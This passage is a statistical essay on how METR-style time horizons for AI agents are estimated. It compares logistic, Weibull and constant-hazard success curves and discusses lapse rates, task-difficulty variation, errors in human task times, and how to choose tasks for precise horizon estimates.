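Here p is the predicted chance of success on each trial. A failure at a predicted 90% subtracts 2.3 from the total, a failure at a predicted 99.9% subtracts 6.9, and the penalty has no upper limit. Under the first curve in the example, a miss at the highest intensity had a probability of about 3 in 10^15, so the blink subtracts 33, more than 14 failures at a predicted 90% would together.

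A curve with a ceiling of 100% can reduce this penalty only by predicting a lower success rate at the highest intensity. Shifting the whole curve sideways would worsen the fit at the other five intensities, so the best-fitting curve is flatter. If the lapse rate can vary between 0 and 6%, the ceiling drops instead. The fitted lapse rate is then 1.4% and the slope is 1.062, close to its value before the blink.

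Wichmann and Hill also simulated observers whose true curves they knew, with lapse rates of 0 to 5%, totals of 120 to 960 trials and seven ways of spacing the stimuli. Fixing the lapse rate at zero shifted the typical threshold estimate by up to 8% of the stimulus range and made the estimated slope up to 30% too shallow. The bias was worst when the test included stimuli easy enough for F to exceed 90%. Adding trials reduced the standard error but not the bias, so large experiments often gave a 95% interval that missed the true value. Fixing the lapse rate at a small positive value worked only if that value was within about one percentage point of the true rate.

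Wichmann and Hill advised estimating the lapse rate along with the threshold and slope, within narrow limits. Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, ran similar simulations and found the same bias from assuming no lapses. But thresholds and slopes stayed biased even when the lapse rate was free to vary as Wichmann and Hill had recommended.

Ordinary trials contain very little information about lapses. Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a help page for a curve-fitting program, shows this with 3,000 simulated trials, 600 at each of five intensities. The simulated observer never lapsed, and had about an 87% chance of being right at the highest intensity. The resulting estimate of the lapse rate was barely more precise than the assumption that went into the fit. Curves with lapse rates of 0, 6.6% and 10% matched the data about equally well despite their different thresholds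 and slopes, because they were almost identical over the tested intensities and differed clearly only above them. Some of the 3,000 trials should have gone to stimuli so easy that any failure had to be a lapse. Estimating one shared lapse rate from several experiments with the same person also helps.

### How better results can shorten a horizon

METR found the same effect in its own data in March 2026, when it examined the assumptions behind its horizons. It counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success and refitted the curve. Although this made the model's results no worse on any task, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

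Both changes come from the slope. The horizons imply a slope of about 0.4 with the real data and about 0.65 with the altered data. On one-minute tasks, the flatter curve predicts a failure rate of 2% and the steeper one about 0.3%, so failures on short tasks make the fitted curve flatter. The two curves cross between five and six hours, where both predict success about 60% of the time. Removing the early failures raises predicted success on tasks shorter than this and lowers it on longer ones. The 80% horizon, which is below the crossing, therefore gets longer, and the 50% horizon, which is above it, gets shorter. On 16-hour tasks, predicted success falls from 46% to 37%, although no result on a long task has changed.

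Opus 4.6 was the only system whose 50% horizon dropped substantially in this experiment, probably because its horizon was the longest and so the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

### An unintended pull toward flat curves

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also flattened the curves by mistake. It should have maximised the log-likelihood alone. Instead it maximised

C × log-likelihood − slope²

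with C set to 10. Statisticians call a penalty like this regularisation, and often use it to keep small data sets from producing extreme estimates. Here it meant that a steep slope had to improve the fit by enough to pay for its own penalty, so every curve came out slightly flatter than the data warranted. METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible next to the likelihood.

Flattening the curve lengthened the 50% horizons of strong AI systems and shortened those of weak ones, with little change in between. This must have made progress look slightly faster than it was. The 80% horizons generally came out too short, and for earlier systems the error was larger than in their 50% horizons.

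Pulling each AI system's slope toward the average slope of all systems is easier to defend than pulling it toward zero. The data on any one system are sparse, so its own slope is a noisy estimate, but nobody expects success on these tasks to be unrelated to their length, as a slope of zero would imply. When METR tried pulling slopes toward the average, predictions of results left out of the fit kept improving as the pull got stronger. In the limit, this method gives all systems the same slope.

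### Other shapes for the curve

METR compared this shared-slope curve with ten other alternatives to its standard fit. One multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, which amounts to a lapse rate of 0.5%. METR based that figure loosely on research into how often people fail at trivial tasks. Another has the same ceiling but also accounts for correlated outcomes between runs on the same task.

A third approach replaces the logistic with a Cauchy curve, 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, which approaches 100% extremely slowly and so can fit failures on easy tasks. But it makes absurd predictions at high success levels. For example, a curve with a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes has a 99% horizon of about a trillionth of a second.

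METR also kept the logistic and Cauchy shapes but chose the parameters by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and observed success rates. A total failure on a task then adds at most 1 to the sum, however confident the prediction was. Four more methods use no single formula for the whole curve. Local linear regression fits a straight line around each task length, using the half of the data closest to it. A monotone spline is a flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer, and isotonic regression applies the same rule with even fewer assumptions about shape. The simplest method averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. The last of the ten methods, the Weibull curve, comes from the study of survival times.

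For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices among these methods changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of the choices shortened the 50% horizon, and many lengthened the 80% horizon. They generally had less effect on the horizons of other AI systems. The table gives approximate values for four of the curves, calculated by removing a correction for errors in task lengths from METR's published figures.

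| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

The ceiling makes surprisingly little difference to the estimate. Opus 4.6 presumably fails short tasks more often than once in 200 attempts, so a lapse rate of 0.5% accounts for only some of those failures.

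Estimating the ceiling from the data causes the same trouble that psychologists had with lapse rates. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a forum essay about overreading METR's chart, one reader fitted a four-parameter curve to AI systems' average success rates on METR's tasks. When the reader left out the tasks that take people only seconds, the fitted ceiling was 70%, which was plainly wrong. Including those tasks raised it to slightly above 100%, which is impossible.

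### Which curve predicts best

To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks, and checked its predictions for the missing family. It scored the predictions by squared error and by likelihood, and the shared slope did best on both. Local linear regression, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic versions had similar scores.

Nguyen and Fithian got the same result after splitting the task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. The shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. A curve that could bend did even better, as long as the bend was the same for all AI systems. METR's flexible curves had shown no such advantage, probably because METR fitted a separate one to each system.

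The improvement was largest for AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. These horizons fall within the 2-to-30-minute range, where difficulty barely rises, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

That flat stretch suggests another explanation for failures on easy tasks. If five-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI systems as half-hour tasks, a straight line in log-odds will predict too few failures on them. The fitted slope will then be too shallow, even for a system that never lapses. In that case, letting the curve bend would be a better correction than adding a ceiling, which accounts for lapses.

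One drawback of a shared slope is that it ranks systems in the same order at every success level, because it fixes the ratio between their horizons at different levels. The reversal between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max therefore disappears by assumption. The cross-validation results show that estimating each slope separately adds more noise than information with this many tasks, not that all AI systems have the same slope.

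### Constant-hazard and Weibull curves

METR chose the logistic curve because it is convenient and fits reasonably well, not because of any theory about how AI systems fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, starts from such a theory. Suppose a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, and the risk of a fatal mistake is the same for every minute of work a human would need. The chance of success then declines with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays over time:

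P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

The risk of failing at each moment is called the hazard, so this is a constant-hazard curve. Its only parameter is h, which is both the 50% horizon and the AI system's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a system that completes 80% of one-hour tasks completes 64% of two-hour tasks. The horizon at any other success level follows directly:

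horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. These ratios are the same for every AI system because there is no slope to estimate.

Ord fitted constant-hazard curves to the results of six AI systems and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, with one parameter fewer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon 59 minutes. Their ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise in the data, to the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts. But the other systems' ratios also fall below 0.32. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts the ratios between 0.17 and 0.25. METR's human testers depart further from the curve. They completed about half of the tasks at 1.5 hours,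 so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%.

A Weibull curve allows for this with a second parameter, the shape k:

P(success) = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

When the shape parameter k is 1, the curve is the constant-hazard curve. When k is below 1, the success rate falls faster across short tasks and more slowly across long ones than the constant-hazard curve does. The ratio between two horizons is the constant-hazard ratio raised to the power 1/k. When k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon.

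In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant-hazard curve as a model of METR's data because Weibull fits gave a shape parameter significantly below 1 for every AI system. Most of the values were close to 0.6 and changed little from older systems to newer ones, while the value for humans was about 0.37. At equal 50% horizons, people would therefore do better than AI systems on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

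Ord expected Opus 4.5's shape to be closer to the human one because its 80% horizon was unusually short for its 50% horizon. The fitted shape was instead similar to that of other AI systems, and Ord tentatively attributes the mismatch to noise. The declining hazard in Ord's title also need not occur within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mix of tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same curve.

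*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) used more uniform tasks and got results closer to Ord's first proposal. It varied the length of tasks within a few families and recorded 10,664 attempts. Constant-hazard decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of AI system and task family. In the other eight, success fell more abruptly, with strong systems almost never failing below a critical length. The paper compared constant-hazard decline only with a straight line and a sudden drop, so it does not show that a constant hazard would beat a Weibull or logistic curve. The rate of decline depended on the kind of task almost as much as on the AI system.

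### What the tested range can tell apart

The next table compares the curves for an AI system with a 50% horizon of four hours.

| Curve | 20% horizon | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 9 hours | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 20 hours | 48 minutes | 19 minutes | 71 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 16 hours | 36 minutes | 10 minutes | 12 seconds |

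The constant-hazard curve is the easiest of the three to rule out. On 16-hour tasks it predicts a success rate of 6%, against 20% for the Weibull curve and 23% for the logistic. Pooling results from many AI systems should reveal a gap this wide, even with few tasks of that length.

The logistic and Weibull curves are much harder to tell apart. At the 50% point, the log-odds of success fall by 0.58 per doubling of task length on the Weibull curve and by 0.6 on the logistic curve. For shorter tasks, the Weibull curve's slope gradually flattens to 0.42, while the logistic curve's stays the same. Between one minute and 16 hours, their predictions differ by at most about four percentage points. The gap is widest for tasks of around 15 minutes, where the logistic curve predicts 92% success and the Weibull curve 88%. Measuring a success rate near 90% with a standard error of two points requires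 about 225 independent tasks of that length, nearly as many as METR's suite has at all lengths combined.

The logistic curve does slightly better than the Weibull curve in the fits that Ord discusses. Ord still leans toward the Weibull as more plausible a priori, but concludes that the data cannot determine which curve is right.

The choice of curve hardly affects the growth of the 50% horizon. A METR employee, commenting on *How to game the METR plot*, replaced the logistic curve with a straight line on the logarithmic scale and still got exponential growth. Another commenter estimated each horizon by local linear regression and found a similar trend. The confidence intervals were somewhat wider because local regression uses only results from tasks with lengths near the 50% point, whereas fitting a logistic curve uses results from tasks of every length.

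The extra precision from fitting a logistic curve is only reliable to the extent that the curve's shape matches the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but none of the six that take two to four hours. An estimate based only on these two groups would put its 50% horizon near two hours. The logistic curve has to pass smoothly through both groups, and it crossed 50% at 59 minutes.

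At high success levels, the estimate depends largely on the curve's shape. In the table, the 99% horizons from the logistic and Weibull curves differ by a factor of six, and Ord estimates a factor of 20 between the curves actually fitted to METR's data. Kwa and colleagues considered their data too limited to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

This uncertainty also affects forecasts of when AI systems will become reliable at tasks of a given length. If the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons stays constant under each curve, the 99% horizon reaches any given length 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon under a constant hazard, 7.7 under the logistic curve, and 10.2 under the Weibull curve. If the horizons double every four months, these lags would be about two years, two and a half years, and nearly three and a half years.

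## What if tasks of the same length are not equally hard?

A success curve for a whole set of tasks can be shallow even when the curve for each kind of task is steep. Suppose a third of the tasks of any given length are as hard for an AI system as average tasks four times as long, another third are as hard as average tasks a quarter as long, and the rest are average. Suppose also that, on the average tasks, the system has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1.5, far steeper than the 0.6 typical of METR's data. The table shows its chances of success.

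| Task length | Easy task | Average task | Hard task | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99.8% | 95% | 50% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 5% | 0.2% | 18% |

The log-odds of the mean success rate fall by 0.75 per doubling of task length, half as much as for tasks of average difficulty. At 15 minutes, the system already passes 95% of the average tasks, so the easy tasks barely raise the mean, but the hard tasks lower it a lot.

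A tester could therefore report two different horizons. The typical horizon is the task length at which the system reaches the chosen success level on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it reaches that level on a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. At 50%, both are one hour here, because the easy and hard tasks offset each other. At 80%, the typical horizon is 32 minutes and the marginal horizon is 16 minutes. Below 50%, the marginal horizon is longer. At 20%, the typical horizon is 1.9 hours and the marginal horizon is 3.7 hours.

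People who give an AI system a task rarely know whether the task is unusually hard for its length, so they usually need the marginal horizon, which averages over all tasks of a given length. Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon this way.

### A dispute about 80% horizons

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR ignored these differences between tasks. Moss fitted an item response model to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. Each task had its own discrimination and a difficulty equal to a linear function of the logarithm of human time plus a random deviation. In the fitted model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder was as hard as an average task about 23 times as long.

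The table compares the resulting 80% horizons with METR's. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a comment by METR's Thomas Kwa, first author of the original time horizon paper, who read two of them off Moss's chart.

| AI system | Typical (Moss) | METR | Marginal (Moss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 minutes | 15 minutes | 48 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 110 minutes | 42 minutes | about 5 minutes |

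Moss had assumed that METR's method gives roughly the typical horizon. Kwa replied that the result is closer to the marginal horizon. When METR fits its curve, the points near one hour include every run on every task of about that length, whether the task is easy or hard. METR doesn't calculate an average difficulty for each length, so it cannot find a typical horizon. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, added that a curve fitted without separate task difficulties absorbs the differences between tasks into its slope.

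Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's method typical, but still doubted that the method was marginal, because METR does not explicitly average over the differences between tasks. Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument, because a curve fitted to the pooled results in the example above would run close to the means in the last column, even if nobody knew which tasks were easy and which were hard.

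In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledged that two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately. Better results on tasks near a system's 20% horizon can therefore lower its 80% horizon.

It is also unclear, as Kwa noted, why Moss's marginal horizons are so short. For a rough calculation, suppose an AI system passes every task below a certain difficulty and fails every task above it. Its typical horizon is the length at which a task of average difficulty for its length is right at that limit. With Moss's spread and a normal distribution, 80% of tasks are at most 3.7 times as hard as average for their length, so the marginal 80% horizon is 3.7 times shorter than the typical one. A system with a more gradual success curve would have a smaller gap. Moss's gaps are more than 20-fold, so the spread in difficulty cannot fully explain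 them. The rest may come from the discriminations, because even a very capable system sometimes fails a task with low discrimination.

Barry had built a separate Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions about plausible values. It also estimated marginal horizons, but its 80% horizons for recent AI systems were about twice METR's. Barry noted that its 50% horizons were often somewhat higher too, and that most of the differences were within the range of uncertainty.

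Barry suspected that the two models disagreed because some task lengths were only estimated. Moss had treated all recorded lengths as exact, so any error in them counted as a difference in difficulty. Barry handled the estimated lengths separately and defined the horizon using only tasks that people had been timed on. Moss agreed that a proper analysis would have to model the errors, and thought that with the public data, results for 80% horizons would depend mostly on prior assumptions.

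The disagreement has less effect on forecasts. Assuming steady exponential growth, Moss predicted that the 80% typical horizon would reach one month in February 2029 and the 80% marginal horizon would do so in October 2030. The 20-month gap is the time the horizon needs, doubling every 4.3 months, to grow by the factor separating the two definitions. The assumed type of growth matters about as much. If growth follows an accelerating quadratic curve, which fits the past data equally well, the marginal date moves to January 2029.

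### Errors in the human times

Errors in recorded task lengths flatten the curve just as differences in difficulty do. Some tasks recorded at one hour really take people 20 minutes and others take three hours, so the success rate at one hour is an average over a range of true lengths. But these errors should not count against an AI system, because they exist only in the data, whereas users really do face a mix of easy and hard one-hour tasks. Kwa expected that removing the errors would raise METR's 80% horizons to the true marginal ones, and that also removing the differences in difficulty would raise them further, to the typical ones.

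The errors in task length are large. Barry measured them in two ways in METR's March study of its modelling assumptions. For tasks that several people had completed, he compared the individual times, which mostly fell within a factor of three of the true length. The average of two successful attempts should be within a factor of two 80% of the time. For tasks with both a human time and an earlier estimate by a researcher, Barry compared the two and concluded that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four.

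Estimates matter most for the longest tasks, few of which have human timings, but they can go wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by a contributor to the largest part of METR's suite, reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

The contributor also points out that a task that takes anywhere from 1 to 10 hours would get about the same measured time as one that takes from 1 to 100 hours. METR averages only successful attempts and paid people for at most eight hours, so the slow attempts on the more variable task would rarely enter the average.

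Random errors in recorded task times make the 50% horizons of the strongest AI systems too long and 80% horizons generally too short. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have times that are too high, just as the top scorers on an exam are more likely to have had a lucky day. A system that passes some of these tasks looks more capable than it is, which raises its 50% horizon. The 80% horizons are generally too short because a few long tasks are recorded as short ones, and systems fail them where the curve predicts almost no failures.

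One crude remedy is to cap all task lengths at eight hours, assuming that some of the longest tasks really take at least that long. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by 10% to 15%. Some horizons still exceeded eight hours, so greatly exaggerated task lengths cannot be the only reason they are long.

METR also tried simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, which estimates what error-free data would have shown by first making the errors worse. The procedure has five steps:

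1. Assume a size for the existing errors. METR used a standard deviation of 1.05 in the natural logarithm of an estimated length, and 0.78 for a single human time, falling with the square root of the number of successful attempts.
2. Multiply each task's length by a random factor, with a variance λ times that of the existing error. METR made 200 altered data sets for each value of λ and left the tasks of a few seconds unchanged.
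3. Fit the success curve to each altered data set and record the horizon.
4. Fit a trend to the results, of the form horizon with extra error = measured horizon × exp(β × λ).
5. Follow the trend back to λ = −1, where the errors would vanish. The corrected horizon is the measured horizon × exp(−β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 76 minutes. With a slope shared by all AI systems, the 50% horizon fell by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. With a Weibull curve, it fell by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes. The curves' estimates differed much less after the correction, which suggests that some of the difference came from how the curves respond to errors in task length. For systems older than Opus 4.5, the correction hardly changed the 50% horizons.

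The correction is very uncertain because there are no data with smaller errors in task length. Even the effect of larger errors, which can be tested, varies widely. When METR added about as much error as the data already contain, the 95% range for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from no change to an increase of 150%. METR's rough judgement is that errors in task length may justify cutting the strongest systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. It thought that 80% horizons should perhaps rise by 20%, with a range from zero to 50%.

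SIMEX also assumes that recorded times scatter around the true ones. Zhao points out that true times can instead scatter around the recorded ones, for example when an expert gives the average length for tasks of a certain kind. Adding error can produce a similar trend in both situations, so the trend can't be used to tell them apart. If true times scatter around recorded ones, extrapolating the trend can overcorrect.

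In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in human times when estimating horizons and growth rates. It accounted for failed human attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and tasks that nobody had completed. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. The modest increase fits METR's view that the choice of tasks is the larger source of uncertainty.

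Errors that shift all task lengths in the same direction affect horizons more. One person's time on a task typically differs from another's by a factor of 2.3, and if every recorded length were off by that much in the same direction, all horizons would shift by the same factor. Including failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who give up on a task would mostly have needed longer than those who finished. METR's correction for random errors shortens Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a similar amount, so it is unclear whether the published figure is too high or too low.

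The growth rate is much more reliable. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that doubles every task length also doubles every horizon and leaves their growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the trend. For example, METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The measured times for long tasks would then be shorter than an ordinary professional needs, and the measured growth would be too slow.

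### Difficulty as a flexible function of time

The models so far assume that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty on average. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible function, f:

log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log₂ t)

Here f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve that is made of joined pieces and never decreases. All AI systems share the same f and slope and differ only in ability. If f is a straight line, the formula gives METR's logistic curve with a shared slope.

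In Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model, a task's difficulty is the value of f at its length, plus a deviation shared by its task family and a deviation of its own. They estimated how large these deviations tend to be at each length and averaged over them to get the success curve. The resulting horizons are therefore marginal, and they come from the explicit averaging that Moss thought METR's method lacked.

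The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. There, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in horizon. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. On tasks of any length, an AI system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon.

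To test the curves, Nguyen and Fithian used four scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, for a total of 12 measures. Two are standard scores for predicted probabilities. One uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, and the other uses the squared error. The remaining two scores directly test the 50% and 80% horizons. For a horizon at success level q, a failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of q points, and a success on a longer task adds 1 − q. At the 80% level, the penalty for a failure below the horizon is therefore four times the penalty for a success above it. The average penalty is lowest when the horizon is at the length where the system actually succeeds 80% of the time.

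Both of their models beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures when tested on task families left out of the fit. This result pools 26 AI systems, and for most individual systems the difference could be due to chance. For the strongest systems, the three curves nearly coincide, so the spline does not settle how long the latest horizons are.

Nguyen and Fithian then compared METR's horizons with the ability scores from their fuller model. These scores have no units, so they stretched and shifted them to fit METR's logarithmic scale. The rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from the fuller model did. METR's straight-line fit uses each system's results on tasks of every length, so the flat region has little influence on the line's overall position. METR's chart may therefore be better for ranking AI systems by ability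 than for estimating how long a task each one can do.

This supports the growth trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute, but it makes the labels in minutes less reliable in the flat region. The same problem could occur at the top of the scale. No one knows how difficulty changes with length beyond the suite's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. If f has another flat stretch there, horizons could rise quickly with little improvement in ability. If f steepens, horizons could almost stop rising while AI systems keep improving at the same rate.

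### Agreement between repeated runs

Differences between tasks also show up when an AI system attempts the same task several times. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of sets of runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with an expected rate of about 60%, so the results are strongly overdispersed. Some of the overdispersion comes from tasks that are hard or easy for every AI system, which their model represents through each task's difficulty. The rest comes from tasks that suit one system and not another.

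Claude Opus 4.6's measured time horizon depends heavily on the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. These are among the public tasks, which make up about 15% of METR's total. When METR left out the public tasks, the system's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, while most other systems' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Opus 4.6 passed every run of one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally very good at this type of optimisation problem.

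A single number for a task's difficulty cannot represent such a strength, so Nguyen and Fithian add a correlation between one AI system's runs on the same task. In their model, the task's difficulty and the system's ability determine only the expected chance of success. The system's actual chance on that task is drawn at random from a beta distribution around this value, and all its runs on the task share that chance. The number of successes then follows a beta-binomial distribution. If the correlation is zero, the runs are independent, and if it is one, they either all succeed or all fail.

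The correlation determines how much repeated runs are worth:

equivalent independent runs = runs / (1 + (runs − 1) × correlation)

On tasks of about two hours, about two thirds of GPT-5's sets of eight runs were either all successes or all failures. A beta-binomial distribution with an average success rate of 50% fits this only if the correlation between runs on the same task is about 0.75. Eight runs on one task then give as much information about the success rate on tasks of that length as 1.3 independent runs. METR's bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole tasks.

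This agreement also makes AI systems more consistent than the fitted curve suggests. If every run were an independent draw with the fitted probability, a system would need a success rate of 84% per run to have an even chance of passing a task four times in a row. At a slope of 0.6, the tasks would have to be almost seven times shorter than the 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026), which found that the tasks need to be only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. A system that has passed a task once is quite likely to pass it again, though its user may have little idea how it will do on a different task.

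### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Differences between tasks can also create a false impression of how AI systems fail. Zhao raises this objection to the falling hazard that Ord inferred from Weibull curves.

Suppose each task has a constant hazard, but half the tasks are fragile, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other half are robust, with a half-life of eight hours. The table shows the chances of success, including the chance that two independent runs on the same task both succeed.

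| Task length | Fragile task | Robust task | One run, average | Two runs both succeed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 92% | 58% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% | 13% |

If all tasks had the same constant hazard, a 58% success rate at one hour would imply 34% at two hours and 12% at four. The actual averages are 45% and 36%, so the hazard seems to fall with time, although it is constant within each task. Nearly all successes on the longer tasks are on robust tasks, which have a low hazard from the start.

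Zhao proves that any logistic success curve with a slope of 0.69 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards. The slope is this low exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for most of METR's published results. The same curve could also come from tasks on which the hazard rises. More data on the success curve would not distinguish these explanations, because they all produce the same curve.

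Repeated runs can distinguish them. With a constant hazard, two runs on a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run on a two-hour version of it, so the chance that both runs succeed on one-hour tasks should equal the chance that a single run succeeds on two-hour tasks. In the table, both are 45%, and each entry in the last column matches the entry one row down in the column before it. If the hazard rises during a task, the two-run success rate will match the one-run rate on tasks less than twice as long, and if it falls, on tasks more than twice as long.

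Zhao measured this shift in doublings of task length, using METR's public data. A value of one indicates a constant hazard. For GPT-5 on the original suite, the estimate was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.54. This means GPT-5 was about as likely to pass a one-hour task in both of two runs as to pass a 74-minute task in a single run. The five strongest systems on the original suite all had intervals entirely below one. On the newer suite, nine of the ten strongest did, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. A falling hazard would give a value above one, and no interval in the main analyses was entirely above one.

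These results do not support a falling hazard, but the case for a rising one depends on several assumptions, including that runs on the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. If runs launched together share a faulty server, for instance, their outcomes will agree too often and the estimated shift will be too small. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches. All five intervals on the original suite were still below one, but on the newer suite only five of the strongest systems had enough such runs, and three of those five had intervals below one. A direct test found no correlation within batches, but it would rarely have detected a modest one.

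The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, apart from the general rise in difficulty. The estimate assumes a logistic success curve, but it does not require the hazard to follow a Weibull curve.

Interpreting the shift as a change in hazard within a task also requires assuming that the first hour of a four-hour task is like a one-hour task. We cannot test this with METR's data, because no task appears at more than one length. If the assumption is wrong, a shift below one may just mean that a task's difficulty for AI systems grows more than proportionally with the time it takes humans. Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths, with repeated attempts at each. The closest existing experiment is in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which found that a constant hazard usually fitted best.

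## Which tasks tell the most about a threshold?

Suppose an AI system's 50% horizon is four hours, and a tester can afford 50 runs to find it. The system would pass nearly all one-minute tasks and fail nearly all month-long ones, and the results would look much the same if its horizon were three hours or six. Tasks of around four hours would tell the tester far more. Fisher information measures how much more. For one run under METR's logistic curve, it is

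information about the threshold = slope² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance of success on the task, and the unit of the threshold is one doubling of task length. The product p × (1 − p) is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.16 at 80% and to 0.01 at 99%, so a run on a task the system passes 99% of the time gives about a twenty-fifth as much information about the threshold as a run on one it passes half the time.

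The slope has a formula of its own, which applies when the threshold is already known:

information about the slope = d² × p × (1 − p)

Here d is the distance between the task's length and the horizon, in doublings. At the horizon d is zero, and every curve with that threshold passes through the same point whatever its slope, so a task there gives no information about the slope. *A maximum-likelihood procedure for estimating psychometric functions* (Shen and Richards, 2012) describes the same effect in hearing tests, where trials at the midpoint of the curve leave the slope undetermined. Further from the horizon, d grows but p × (1 − p) shrinks, and tasks give the most information about the slope at success rates of 8% and 92%.

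Unless a source is named, the trial counts, intervals and costs in the rest of this section are original calculations from these formulas for idealised tests.

The standard error is one divided by the square root of the total information. With 50 independent tasks at the horizon and a slope of 0.6, the total is 50 × 0.36 × 0.25, or 4.5, and the standard error is 0.47 doublings. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is 0.92 doublings or a factor of 1.9. For a measured horizon of four hours, the interval runs from 2.1 to 7.6 hours. Four times as many tasks would narrow it to between 2.9 and 5.5 hours.

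The number of tasks needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to the square of the slope, so flatter curves need many more tasks. At a slope of 0.4, the same 50 tasks locate the horizon to within a factor of 2.6 each way, and matching the precision at 0.6 takes 2.25 times as many tasks. The problem is worst for systems with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with length. If the slope there is a quarter of its usual value, a tester needs sixteen times as many tasks to estimate the horizon in minutes with the same precision.

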